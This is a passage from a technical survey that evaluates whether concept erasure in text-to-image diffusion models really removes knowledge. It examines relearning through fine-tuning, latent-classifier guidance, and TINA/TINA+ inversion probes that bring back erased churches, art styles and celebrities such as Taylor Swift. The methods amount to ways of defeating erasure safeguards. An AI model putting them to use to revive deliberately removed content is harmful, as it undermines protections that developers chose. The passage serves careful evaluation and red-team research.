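| SPM | 29 | 65 | 63 | 53 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 |
| MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Ablating Concepts and SPM had not fully erased golf balls before the retraining, so the results for ESD-u and SalUn are more informative. Both went from zero to about half the original model's rate.

George and colleagues count a concept as revived when the classifier finds it in at least 30 per cent of pictures and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. By that standard, golf balls never returned in models erased with UCE, MACE or Receler, so *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) overstates the result by describing a consistent revival across all the methods examined.

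However, the training pictures were partly related to the erased concepts. ESD-u crossed the threshold after the fourth subject, when it had been trained on 200 pictures of golf equipment and golf courses. The classifier may have missed a few small or half-hidden balls, and even pictures without balls show the settings where they are found. The results for styles are weaker evidence still. With ESD-u, Van Gogh's style rose from 8 to 44 per cent, but the training pictures included Impressionism, Fauvism and Expressionism, which share some of his colours and brushwork.

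In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased cars, ships and birds together, then trained the model for 1,000 steps on a small set of generated pictures of more distant subjects, such as trout, bees, roses, lobsters and oak trees. The rate at which CLIP recognised the erased objects rose from 19.2 to 99.0 per cent with ESD, and from 0.2 to 99.5 per cent with EraseDiff. Pictures of lobsters and roses contain hardly anything about cars, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. This recovery is much better evidence that a concept survived erasure than its return after DreamBooth. ESD and EraseDiff probably make a fragile change to the network's predictions, which ordinary training on almost anything undoes.

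With UCE, the rate barely moved, from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent, and with MACE it fell from 4.5 to 3.3. But Lu and colleagues' tests with fitted word vectors and completion indicate that a UCE model can still draw the erased object. The fine-tuning test prompts for the object by name, and UCE edits how the model responds to that name. Training on lobsters probably does little to change the model's response to the word "car". So although a concept's return after unrelated training is good evidence that the model retained it, a concept that doesn't return may still be there under another input.

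MACE's resistance also depends on the concept. After Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase 100 celebrities and then trained the model on ten others, the detection rate for the erased celebrities rose from 4.2 to 39.1 per cent. With UCE, the rate stayed below 1 per cent.

### A proof that some return is inevitable

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a highly simplified diffusion model that predicts noise with a single matrix, as $Wz_t$. In this model, a concept occupies a set of directions $\mathcal{C}$. A successful erasure makes the matrix zero in those directions, so $P_{\mathcal{C}}W = 0$, where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the projection onto $\mathcal{C}$. They argue that further training must change the weights in $\mathcal{C}$ if the training data overlaps with the concept at all, and that some return is therefore inevitable.

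If so, a concept could return to a model with no residual knowledge of it, and even training on seemingly unrelated pictures would prove less than it appears to. But a change of weights in $\mathcal{C}$ is not the same as a return of the concept. Under their assumptions, the gradient of the loss in those directions works out as

$$P_{\mathcal{C}}\nabla_W\mathcal{L} = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_{\mathcal{C}}$$

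whatever the training pictures show. It is never zero, because the added noise has a component in every direction and the model must learn to predict it. If the pictures contain nothing in $\mathcal{C}$, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it, so it will not draw the concept. The proof covers this case as well as a real return, and the experiments are better evidence.

### How much training the erased model saves

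When the training pictures do show the concept, the informative quantity is how much less training the erased model needs than a comparable model that never learned it. If they need $n_{\text{erased}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ steps to reach the same recovery rate, the saving is

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{erased}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose an erased model is retrained on pictures of churches, and after 200 steps a detector finds a church in half of its images. If a model that has never seen a church needs 2,000 steps to reach the same rate, the erased model needed 90 per cent fewer steps, and its weights must have kept a great deal. If that model needs only 250 steps, the difference is 20 per cent, and most of what the erased model draws could have come from the retraining pictures. A test that stops at 500 steps and reports only that churches came back would give the same result in both cases.

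The two models should differ only in the concept. A network with random weights, like those in the tests of 2026, would have to learn stone, sky and perspective along with churches, so comparing against it would overstate how much the erased model's remaining knowledge of churches speeds up retraining. The erasure method can also cause the test to understate this effect. Gradient ascent deliberately raises the model's errors on churches, and the model may need many steps just to undo this, even if it has kept some knowledge of them.

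Neither Liu and Zhang nor George and colleagues report such a comparison. Liu and Zhang give recovery rates after runs of a set length. George and colleagues came closer by also training the erased models on each related subject separately and counting the passes needed to reach the CLIP threshold, up to a limit of 91. This gives $n_{\text{erased}}$ but not $n_{\text{new}}$. Measuring $n_{\text{new}}$ for Stable Diffusion takes a lot of compute, because it means training a large model again on data without the concept.

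Siddiqui and colleagues could do this because they worked with small image classifiers. They trained these on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and used several methods to make them forget 500 unusual photographs of airplanes. For comparison, they trained another classifier from scratch without those photographs. It labelled just under half of them correctly, and its accuracy on them hardly changed after further training on the rest of the collection. Several of the unlearned classifiers started at about the same accuracy, but the same further training raised it to nearly 100 per cent. The further training included none of the forgotten photographs, so the difference must come from what unlearning had left in the weights.

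The comparison worked only for unusual photographs. The classifier trained from scratch labelled typical airplanes almost perfectly without having been trained on those photographs, so the unlearned classifiers could hardly do better. Similarly, a generator never trained on churches may come close to producing one from what it learned about other buildings, in which case even a complete erasure would be quick to reverse.

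Siddiqui and colleagues also found that classifiers were more resistant to relearning when unlearning had moved their weights further from the original ones. The most resistant had the lowest accuracy on other photographs, the same trade-off as with gradient ascent and STEREO. Further training can also repair this damage, which can look like the erased knowledge returning. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a study of language models, found that training on mathematics problems raised scores on the erased subject for five of six methods. With one of them, GradDiff, scores on a broad test of general knowledge also rose, so the model may simply have improved overall. The equivalent check for an image generator would be to measure how well it draws unrelated objects before and after the training that brings churches back.

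## Late 2025: steering generation with a latent classifier

A tester can use their pictures to train a second, much smaller network that steers the erased model while it generates, instead of retraining the erased model on them. Lu and colleagues added such a probe to the final version of their paper, for the NeurIPS conference at the end of 2025. The small network is a latent classifier, which estimates how likely a half-finished latent is to contain the concept. At every step of generation, the tester works out which change to the latent would raise that estimate and moves the latent slightly in that direction. The erased model's weights stay the same, and the tester doesn't have to search for a special prompt or seed.

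### Guidance from a separate classifier

The probe uses classifier guidance, the older technique that classifier-free guidance has largely replaced in image generators. It follows from Bayes' rule. For a noisy latent $z_t$ and a concept $c$,

$$p(z_t \mid c) = \frac{p(z_t)\,p(c \mid z_t)}{p(c)}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The term $\log p(c)$ does not depend on the latent, so it drops out of the gradient:

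$$\nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t \mid c) = \nabla_{z_t}\log p(z_t) + \nabla_{z_t}\log p(c \mid z_t)$$

The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density, which points from any latent towards more likely ones. The score for latents that contain the concept is therefore the model's score plus the gradient of the classifier's log-probability.

A diffusion model predicts noise and not a score, but one gives the other. If we know the clean latent $z_0$, the noisy latent $z_t$ follows a bell curve centred on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0$ with variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, and its score is

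$$-\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0}{1-\bar\alpha_t} = -\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

In practice, many clean latents could lie behind the same noisy one. The overall score then depends on the average of $\epsilon$ over all of them, which is what a network learns to predict when its loss is a squared error. So $\nabla\log p(z_t) \approx -\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, and Bayes' rule becomes a rule for changing the predicted noise:

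$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t) - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log p_\phi(c \mid z_t)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights and $s$ for the guidance strength. A strength of 1 follows Bayes' rule, and higher values exaggerate the classifier's effect.

In classifier-free guidance, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions serves as the classifier term, so an ordinary prompt already relies on an implicit classifier inside the diffusion model. ESD trains this implicit classifier to steer away from the concept when the prompt names it, and UCE with an empty guide phrase reduces its steering to nearly zero. The probe adds a separate classifier that the edit did not change.

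This makes it a fairly direct test of whether erasure caused removal or only avoidance. If the model only avoids churches, a working classifier should be able to select them from what the model generates without a prompt, but if they were removed, there would be few to select.

### The probe's update

Lu and colleagues apply the guidance to the latent itself. Let $f$ be the classifier's raw output and $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ the probability it assigns to the concept. They use the binary cross-entropy loss, which for the answer "the concept is present" is simply $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to the latent is

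$$g_t = \nabla_{z_t}\left(-\log p\right) = -(1-p)\,\nabla_{z_t} f$$

and the update is a step down this gradient:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - s_{\text{clf}}\,\sigma_t\,g_t$$

Since the loss is the negative of the log-probability, a step down its gradient increases the classifier's term in Bayes' rule. The strength is $s_{\text{clf}}$, and $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level, following Dhariwal and Nichol. Here $\sigma_t$ probably means the weight of the noise in the latent, $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, rather than the fresh noise it denoted in the noise probe.

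The earlier example had a latent value of 1 and a noise level of 0.8. Suppose the classifier gives the latent a 20 per cent chance of containing a church, and $f$ rises by 0.05 for every unit added to the latent value. Then $g_t = -0.8 \times 0.05 = -0.04$, and with a strength of 5 the value becomes $1 + 5 \times 0.8 \times 0.04 = 1.16$.

The effect of this push depends on the erased model's next prediction. If the model still predicts a noise of 0.5, the estimated clean value rises from 1 to $(1.16 - 0.8 \times 0.5)/0.6 = 1.27$, so the push has become part of the picture. If it predicts 0.7, the estimate stays at $(1.16 - 0.8 \times 0.7)/0.6 = 1$, so the model has treated the push as noise, and later steps will remove it. A model that can draw churches should often keep a push towards a church, while one that cannot should more often remove it, though it may still keep a push that happens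 to lead to some other plausible building.

The factor $1-p$ weakens the guidance as the classifier's probability $p$ rises. At a probability of 20 per cent, the guidance has 80 per cent of its full strength, and at 99 per cent it has 1 per cent.

The push also weakens as the noise level falls, but mostly in the second half of generation. Under Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the noise is still weighted at about 0.85 halfway through and about 0.32 when a tenth of the steps remain. The classifier therefore still affects the image while the details form, unlike the original model in the completion test.

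The gradient passes only through the classifier, not the erased model, so two erased models that reach the same latent at the same step receive the same push. Only the strength of the push can vary, and Lu and colleagues tried 24 values for it. In textual inversion, by contrast, the tester fits a new word vector to each erased model, so the probe differs between models.

### Training a classifier on noisy latents

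An ordinary image classifier would be of little use for steering generation because it learns from finished pictures, and a latent in the early steps looks like static. Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the concept given the noisy latent, which is lower or higher than the probability given the finished picture, depending on how much the noise hides.

The classifier also needs the timestep as an input, because the same latent value can be weak evidence at one noise level and strong evidence at another. Suppose one position of the clean latent is always 1 in pictures of churches and always -1 in other pictures, and both kinds are equally common. The log-odds that a noisy value $z$ came from a church are then $2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. Early in generation, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.04$, a value of 0.5 gives a probability of 55 per cent. Later, with $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$,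 the same value gives 90 per cent. A classifier without the timestep would give the same intermediate probability in both cases, so it would steer too strongly at the start and too weakly later.

The group published its church classifier in November 2025. According to its model card, DiffusionConceptErasure's *Church Latent Classifier (Stable Diffusion v1.4)* (2025), the network has three layers. The first turns the 16,384 numbers of the latent into 1,024, the second reduces these to 512, and the third produces a single output. The timestep enters as two numbers, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which a small extra layer converts and adds to the first layer's result. The classifier has about 17.3 million weights, which is about a fiftieth of the number in the denoising network but far more than the 768 numbers in Concept Inversion's word vector.

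The classifier's simple design limits what it can contribute. Each of the 1,024 units in the first layer holds a pattern the size of a whole latent, and the gradient at any step is a mixture of these patterns. Most image classifiers apply the same small feature detectors across the whole picture, but this one has separate weights for every position, so it would have to learn a pointed window again for each place it might appear. It probably responds mainly to layout, such as a tall shape in the middle with sky on both sides. If so, the fine detail in a recovered church must come from the erased model.

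Lu and colleagues trained the classifier with binary cross-entropy, giving extra weight to pictures that contain the concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} = -\big[w\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for the concept and 0 for anything else, and $w$ is the extra weight, which keeps the classifier from scoring well by always predicting 0 when pictures of the concept are rare. The weighting adds the constant $\log w$ to the classifier's best possible output $f$. This leaves the direction of the push unchanged but alters its size through the factor $1-p$, so a strength of 1 no longer corresponds exactly to Bayes' rule.

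Each training batch included seven noisy versions of the latents. Lu and colleagues drew the timesteps from a power-law distribution that favours the noisier ones, trained for 70 passes through the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pictures. Favouring noisy latents makes sense because every generation starts from pure noise and its layout forms early. However, according to DiffusionConceptErasure, the classifier will probably distinguish best at moderate noise, since extreme noise hides the signal. During the first few steps, its gradient may reflect the average picture of a church more than anything forming in the latent.

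According to the model card, the classifier was trained on latents from Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, but the card doesn't give the source of the pictures. If they were photographs, they would add information from outside Stable Diffusion, including views of churches it rarely produces. If the original model generated them, they would carry over the way that model depicts churches, as the completion test does. In either case, the information does not come from the erased model.

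### How often the concept returns

The table compares classifier guidance, the noise probe and a combination of the two. The figures come from a summary on the website Paper Notes of Lu and colleagues' final paper. The summary's rates for the older probes match those in the preprint.

| Method | Extra noise only (%) | Classifier only (%) | Classifier and extra noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
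| UCE | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| RECE | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Task vector | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

With both kinds of steering, UCE and ESD-x produce the erased object almost as often as the unedited model does when prompted with the object's name (about 78 per cent). This is not very surprising, since fitted word vectors had already come close to these rates. But the agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of the probe, because a word vector works through the text and the classifier works on the image.

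RECE's 36.7 per cent is harder to explain as a measure of what the model can draw. RECE edits only the cross-attention layers that UCE edits, yet the object returns about twice as often with UCE, so the gap must come from how the edited layers respond to the prompt during the probe. If that prompt includes the concept's name, RECE may counteract the classifier more strongly than UCE does. If this explanation is right, a blank prompt would remove most of the effect and bring the two rates closer together. Until someone tests this, the 36.7 per cent figure does not show that RECE removed half of what UCE left behind.

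Classifier guidance brings the object back in 30.2 per cent of the task-vector model's pictures. No earlier probe except inpainting had done so in more than 11 per cent. On their project page, Lu and colleagues describe this kind of result as revealing hidden traces in models that had withstood other probes.

That may be right, but the comparison with completion also supports another explanation. After ten steps, the original model has roughly laid out the object, and the task-vector model still fails to finish it. The classifier also supplies something like a layout, so its success must come from something else. It could be correcting the latent at every step, which would help a model that can draw churches but tends to drift away from them. Forty more steps of steering could also have added features that the model would never have drawn by itself.

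For STEREO, the classifier and the noise achieve little separately but reach 20.3 per cent together, close to the 21.2 per cent from completion after ten steps. Completion gives the model an unfinished picture, while the classifier supplies a series of corrections. Since two different kinds of help give similar results, STEREO probably leaves the model some ability to draw the object, even though the model never drew it when prompted by name.

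Only gradient ascent stays below 5 per cent throughout. The differences between its three rates are too small to interpret, because the standard deviations in Lu and colleagues' other probes are mostly between 1 and 3 points.

The number of attempts also affects these rates. If Lu and colleagues kept only the best picture from the 24 guidance strengths, as they did with the 24 pictures per prompt in the noise probe, a fairly rare success could produce a high rate. If each picture has a 2.5 per cent chance of success, 24 independent attempts with a perfect choice among them will succeed 46 per cent of the time. The noise probe had the same number of attempts, so it provides a rough baseline. UCE scored 21.9 per cent there and 45.6 per cent with the classifier, and the task-vector model scored 11.0 and 30.2 per cent, so the classifier must contribute something beyond extra attempts. The combined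 probe may have involved a search over both noise and strength, in which case part of its further gain is due to chance.

### Whether the classifier reveals the concept or supplies it

The case for residual knowledge starts with what the classifier and the erased model each contribute. A classifier can recognise a church without being able to draw one. It supplies a direction, and the erased model has to turn the latent into a coherent picture, with stonework and shadows in the right places. This is a reasonable account when the classifier is so simple.

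Classifier guidance of the same kind, over the same range of strengths, produces the object in nearly half the pictures from models erased with ESD-x and UCE, but in only 3.7 per cent of those from models erased with gradient ascent. So the classifier can't make the detector find the object in just any diffusion model's output. The result must also depend on something in the network, most obviously the ability to draw the object.

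Adding noise raises UCE's rate by 30 points, which supports the same conclusion. Fresh noise carries no information about churches and partly overwrites what earlier pushes put into the latent, so it should lower the rate if the classifier were slowly writing a church into the latent. Noise probably helps because it lets the layout change again after a bad start, giving the classifier more chances to lead the model to a church. The argument is weaker if the combined probe also had more attempts.

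The main objection is that the classifier learned the concept from examples. Its 17.3 million weights can hold far more information about churches than a fitted word vector can, and the tester applies them at every step. The layout of a church, the usual place of its steeple and the brightness of the sky behind it may come from the classifier. The erased model would then only have to fill in stone and glass, which it can do for any building. Concept Inversion raises the same doubt, but it limits the tester to passing information through a single word, whereas the classifier's information goes straight into the latent.

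A strong gradient can also override the model. Even if the denoising network treats the gradient's push as noise, some of it will remain in the finished latent when the strength is high enough. Lu and colleagues' scaling by noise level makes this less likely in the last steps, when the network has few chances left to remove the push, but the strength multiplies that scaling and has no natural upper limit.

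The pictures might also fool a detector without showing the concept. Small changes to many numbers can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. If $f$ rises by 0.01 for each unit added to any of the 16,384 numbers in a latent, adding 0.02 to each of them raises $f$ by about 3.3, which takes the probability from 20 to 87 per cent. Nobody would see such a change in the picture. When Ho and Salimans proposed guidance without a classifier, they worried that classifier guidance in general might improve scores that depend on classifiers without improving the pictures, because it resembles an attack on an image classifier.

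For this probe, though, fooling the latent classifier would more often lower the recovery rate than raise it. Once an invisible pattern fools the classifier, the factor $1-p$ removes most of the guidance, and the model generates what it would have generated anyway. The recovery rate is measured with ResNet-50, a different network that classifies the finished pixels. A pattern that fools one classifier sometimes fools another, but the step from latents to pixels makes this less likely. As with completion, the greater risk is probably that a detector with only ten labels mistakes a town hall for a church.

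General damage to the gradient-ascent model is unlikely to fully explain its failure under guidance. The STEREO model was equally damaged, but when the classifier and noise were used together, the concept returned five times as often as in the gradient-ascent model.

But gradient ascent is no better a negative control here than it was for textual inversion. The classifier steers generation towards the latents on which gradient ascent trained the network to make large errors. An undamaged model that was never trained on churches would make ordinary predictions there, and the classifier might well steer it to a passable building. The gradient ascent result therefore shows that the classifier sometimes fails, but not whether it would fail on a model that merely lacks the concept.

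The 30.2 per cent for the task-vector model can therefore be read as residual knowledge only if we assume that the classifier could do little with a sound model that had no concept of the object. Nobody has tested this assumption. The conclusion depends much less on it for UCE and ESD-x, because ordinary random sampling without a classifier already brought the object back in 17 to 20 per cent of their pictures.

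### Comparisons that would decide between the two

The most useful test would be to run the same classifier on a working model that never learned the concept. Lu and colleagues tested only edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had learned all thirteen concepts. An untrained network, like the one Xiang and colleagues used for seeds in 2026, would be too lenient a comparison because it can't draw anything and so may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept.

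Retraining a large generator without churches is expensive, but a tester can instead use a concept that the original Stable Diffusion has not learned, such as a character who first appeared after its training data was collected. The tester trains a latent classifier on pictures of the character and uses it to guide the unedited model, so only the small classifier needs training. If the character appears in 30 per cent of the generated pictures, the task-vector result is very weak evidence of residual knowledge. If the character almost never appears, the result is good evidence, provided the character is no harder to build from familiar parts than a church or a parachute.

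The unedited model is also worth testing with the church classifier and a blank prompt, to show how often the guidance succeeds when the knowledge is certainly there. If the unedited model reached only 50 per cent, UCE's 45.6 per cent would be close to the maximum.

A second approach is to plot the recovery rate against the guidance strength. Suppose the classifier scores churches 99 times as high as other pictures, and guidance at strength $s$ multiplies the odds of a church by $99^s$. The table shows the percentage of pictures that would then show a church, for models that generate churches at different rates without guidance.

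| Strength | One picture in 1,000 | One in about 100,000 | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 90.8 | 9.0 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 90.8 | 0.1 |
| 4 | over 99.9 | 99.9 | 8.8 |
| 5 | over 99.9 | over 99.9 | 90.5 |

The first column corresponds to pure avoidance, and the last to a removal that made churches a million times rarer. Both models draw churches most of the time if the tester goes up to a strength of 5. A tester who tries many strengths and keeps only the best result would find no difference between them, although the second model needs three more units of strength. Those extra units measure how much the edit lowered the likelihood of churches, because each unit multiplies the odds by 99 and three multiply them by nearly a million.

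The middle column shows what ESD would achieve if it worked perfectly. Its starting formula divides the probability of each image by $P(c \mid x)^\eta$, and guidance multiplies it by the outside classifier's estimate of $P(c \mid x)$, raised to the power $s$. If that estimate matches the original model's, guidance at strength $\eta$ cancels the erasure exactly, and stronger guidance makes churches more likely than they were in the original model. So even an edit that matched its formula exactly for every prompt would fail this probe at moderate guidance strength. In that case, the recovery would show only that ESD is designed to make a concept rarer, not to make the model incapable of drawing it.

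Real guidance only approximates this arithmetic. At high strengths the latent leaves the range on which the network was trained, and the pictures break down before the object appears in all of them. The rate at which the object appears should therefore rise with strength and then fall. If the object appeared at low strengths in clean pictures, that would suggest the model needed only slight guidance to produce it. If it appeared only at strengths where unrelated parts of the picture were also breaking down, the classifier would be the more likely source. Lu and colleagues tried 24 strengths, so they had the data to plot this curve, but the rates above give only one figure per method.

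Their experiment meets the requirement that the detector be separate from the guiding classifier, since ResNet-50 took no part in the steering. A second detector of another design would strengthen the result. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on text-to-video models, checks a classifier's results against CLIP. When negative prompting was the erasure method, the probe raised the classifier's recovery rate to 35 per cent and the CLIP score from 0.142 to 0.153, compared with 0.158 for the original model. A rise in both measures is harder to explain as one detector's mistake. CLIP can't serve as this check if it is also used to select the pictures, as it was in the noise probe.

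Detectors of any kind may still accept part of an object as the whole. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found that some pictures that satisfied their detector had only the concept's textures or parts. They also note that existing probes, including those of Lu and colleagues, differ in how much information about the concept they supply. In their own experiments, they compared each targeted intervention with a random one. The equivalent control for a latent classifier would be a second classifier trained on the same pictures with shuffled labels, with its pushes on the latent matched in size to those of the real one. Because this second classifier would have no information about churches, it would show how much of the recovery comes merely from disturbing the latent. For the same reason, it would not show whether the real classifier supplies the church's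 appearance or only guides the model towards what it still retains.

Human judges could catch the town halls that the detector labels as churches and the textures it labels as objects. Lu and colleagues illustrate the probe with sample pictures, but their recovery rates come from the detector. Pham and colleagues had already used 50 human raters to test whether fitted word vectors brought back an art style, so human judging is practical. For the latent classifier, the judges would need to see guided pictures from the erased model mixed with guided pictures from a model that never learned the concept, without knowing which model made each picture.

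## 2026: tests on a network that has learned nothing

In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues ran inversion on a denoising network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a sound probe should never find a concept in it. The same group had published a probe called TINA in March as proof that erased models keep their visual knowledge. On the random network, TINA produced Van Gogh's style in 60 per cent of cases. The group then built a stricter version, TINA+, to prevent such false positives.

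### Inverting a picture with no text

TINA searches for a seed latent that reproduces a picture of the erased concept, keeping the prompt empty during both inversion and generation. Text interferes with the search because the erased model steers away from the concept when given its name. On a model from which ESD had erased tench, inversion with text recovered the fish in only 30 per cent of cases. With an empty prompt, plain DDIM inversion keeps a picture's layout but loses brushstrokes and other fine detail. Xiang and colleagues attribute the loss to errors that build up from step to step.

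To reduce these errors, TINA returns to the exact relation between neighbouring latents:

$$z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing), \qquad a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}, \qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t} - a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The correct $z_t$ is a fixed point, which means that putting it into the right-hand side returns the same value. TINA starts from the plain DDIM estimate and uses gradient descent to reduce the mismatch:

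$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fp}} = \lVert a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) - z_t\rVert^2$$

In the earlier example, with $a_t = 0.75$ and $b_t = 0.35$, plain inversion started from a latent value of 1.1 and returned 0.965 instead of 1. Suppose the network predicts a noise of 0.5 when the latent value is 1, and 0.535 when it is 0.965. Putting 0.965 into the right-hand side gives $0.825 + 0.35 \times 0.535 = 1.012$, which is 0.047 more than the value put in. Putting in 1 gives 1, so the mismatch there is zero, and gradient descent reduces the mismatch by moving the estimate from 0.965 towards 1.

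Xiang and colleagues used 25 rounds of this at each of 50 steps. With ESD, they recovered tench in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 46 per cent when they used too few rounds. Across five erasure methods, TINA recovered tench in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for EasyInv, another recent inversion method. One of the five was STEREO, against which searched tokens and fitted word vectors had each succeeded in at most 2 per cent of cases. Xiang and colleagues call a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that visual knowledge persists.

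The group also looked at what the seeds do inside models erased with ESD, using 50 seeds for each of four objects. In plots that placed similar items close together, the seeds showed little grouping by object, but the network's internal activations formed four distinct clusters. Xiang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the knowledge is still there. But the seeds must carry enough information to reproduce pictures of four quite different objects, and a network might separate them by layout or colour without having learned any of the objects. The same plot for an untrained network would help settle this.

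### What the untrained network reproduced

For the control, Xiang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion's denoising network random weights. They inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of the singer Taylor Swift, all made with the original model, and regenerated each picture from its seed. A 129-class style classifier judged the regenerated Van Gogh pictures. To count as Swift, a face had to match her better than any other celebrity the detector could recognize. The table compares these false-positive rates with the rates for two erased models.

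| Probe | Van Gogh, ESD (%) | Van Gogh, STEREO (%) | Van Gogh, untrained (%) | Taylor Swift, untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion, no text | – | – | 48 | 86 |
| TINA | 70 | 44 | 60 | 88 |
| TINA with a noised start | – | – | 28 | 60 |
| TINA+ | 60 | 46 | 0 | 0 |

With TINA, the untrained network reproduces Van Gogh's style more often than the model erased with STEREO does. Its rate is within ten percentage points of the ESD model's, a gap that chance could easily produce with 50 pictures each. TINA's recovery rates for this style are therefore not evidence of residual knowledge. The same doubt applies to plain inversion with an empty prompt, which recovered objects in more than 90 per cent of Weng and colleagues' pictures when they had full access to the erased model.

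An untrained network could pass through simple rescaling. If it predicts noise close to zero for every input, the exact relation becomes approximately $z_t = a_t z_{t-1}$, so each inversion step only shrinks the latent and each generation step enlarges it by the same factor. Under Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the seed is then the original picture's latent at about 7 per cent of its strength, and generation scales it back up, returning any picture intact. A real untrained network will not predict exactly zero, but the measurements of Xiang and colleagues fit this account. On the untrained network, the latents shrank during inversion when they should have grown.

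### Checking the energy of a latent

TINA+ looks for this shrinkage. It measures a latent's energy, $S_t = \lVert z_t\rVert^2$, which is the sum of the squares of its $D = 16{,}384$ numbers. When noise spoils a clean latent $z_0$ in the ordinary way, the energy at step $t$ has three parts: what remains of the picture's own energy, the energy of the noise, and a cross term that depends on how far the two happen to line up. The cross term averages zero, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and the squared noise averages 1 per number. The expected energy is therefore

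$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

and its variance is

$$v_t = 2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2 D + 4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\lVert z_0\rVert^2$$

The standardised deviation, $r_t = (S_t - m_t)/\sqrt{v_t}$, gives the distance from the expected energy in standard deviations. TINA+ adds a penalty to the search when the energy is more than ten standard deviations too low:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}} = \max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2$$

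For a clean latent with an energy of 12,000, the expected energy at the step where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ is $0.5 \times 12{,}000 + 0.5 \times 16{,}384 = 14{,}192$. The variance is $8{,}192 + 12{,}000 = 20{,}192$, so the standard deviation is about 142. A latent with an energy of 10,000 at that step is about 29.5 standard deviations too low, and its penalty is $(29.5-10)^2$, or about 380. Energies above roughly 12,770 are not penalized. In the imaginary network that always predicts zero, the same picture's seed would have an energy of about 56, which is about 90 standard deviations below its expected value.

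In a trained network, the predicted noise replaces the energy lost as the picture's contribution fades. On the original Stable Diffusion, the penalty stays inactive and TINA+ follows almost the same path with or without it. In an untrained network, the fixed-point loss conflicts with the penalty, because the loss favours latents that shrink and the penalty pushes their numbers away from zero. The compromise presumably no longer matches the steps that generation will take, so the picture is spoiled.

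The other change is the noised start. Instead of inverting the first tenth of the steps, TINA+ adds random noise to the clean latent and begins from there:

$$z_{t_a} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t_a}}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t_a}}\,\epsilon$$

Xiang and colleagues introduced it because these early steps are numerically fragile. When the latent has almost no noise, $v_t$ is tiny, so small errors look like huge deviations. The noised start probably also makes the test harder to pass by copying, because generation has to end by removing added noise that inversion never recorded. A trained network can do this but an untrained one cannot, which would explain why the noised start alone cut the false positives from 60 to 28 per cent for Van Gogh and from 88 to 60 per cent for Swift.

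Xiang and colleagues built the penalty into the search rather than running the old search and then rejecting any result with too little energy. A rejected result would still be a recognisable picture, whereas TINA+ turns it into a visible failure. The drawback is that a normal energy at the end is no longer independent evidence that the path is sound, because the search itself adjusts the energy. That evidence has to come from the results on the untrained network.

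### What TINA+ finds in erased models

The penalty hardly changes the erased models' results. For Van Gogh's style, the average over eight erasure methods goes from 69.5 per cent with TINA to 66.8 per cent with TINA+. For tench, the average over the five methods that appear in both papers is 72 per cent with either test. If these results had been false positives, we might expect the penalty to reduce them sharply as well. The erased models evidently do not depend on collapsing energy to reproduce the pictures.

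The next table compares TINA+ with UnlearnDiffAtk, the best of the five text-based searches in these tests.

| Concept | UnlearnDiffAtk, average of eight methods (%) | TINA+, average of eight methods (%) | UnlearnDiffAtk, STEREO (%) | TINA+, STEREO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 49.75 | 89.5 | 10 | 78 |
| Garbage truck | 39.25 | 79.25 | 6 | 66 |
| Parachute | 56.75 | 88.5 | 6 | 80 |
| Tench | 32.25 | 75.0 | 2 | 66 |
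| Van Gogh's style | 46.9 | 66.8 | 0 | 46 |

The averages don't show how differently the two probes' results vary across erasure methods. For churches, UnlearnDiffAtk ranges from 4 per cent with Scissorhands to 98 per cent with Forget-Me-Not, while TINA+ stays between 90 and 94 per cent for seven of the eight methods and falls below that range only with STEREO. The text search is the better probe when the edit is weak.

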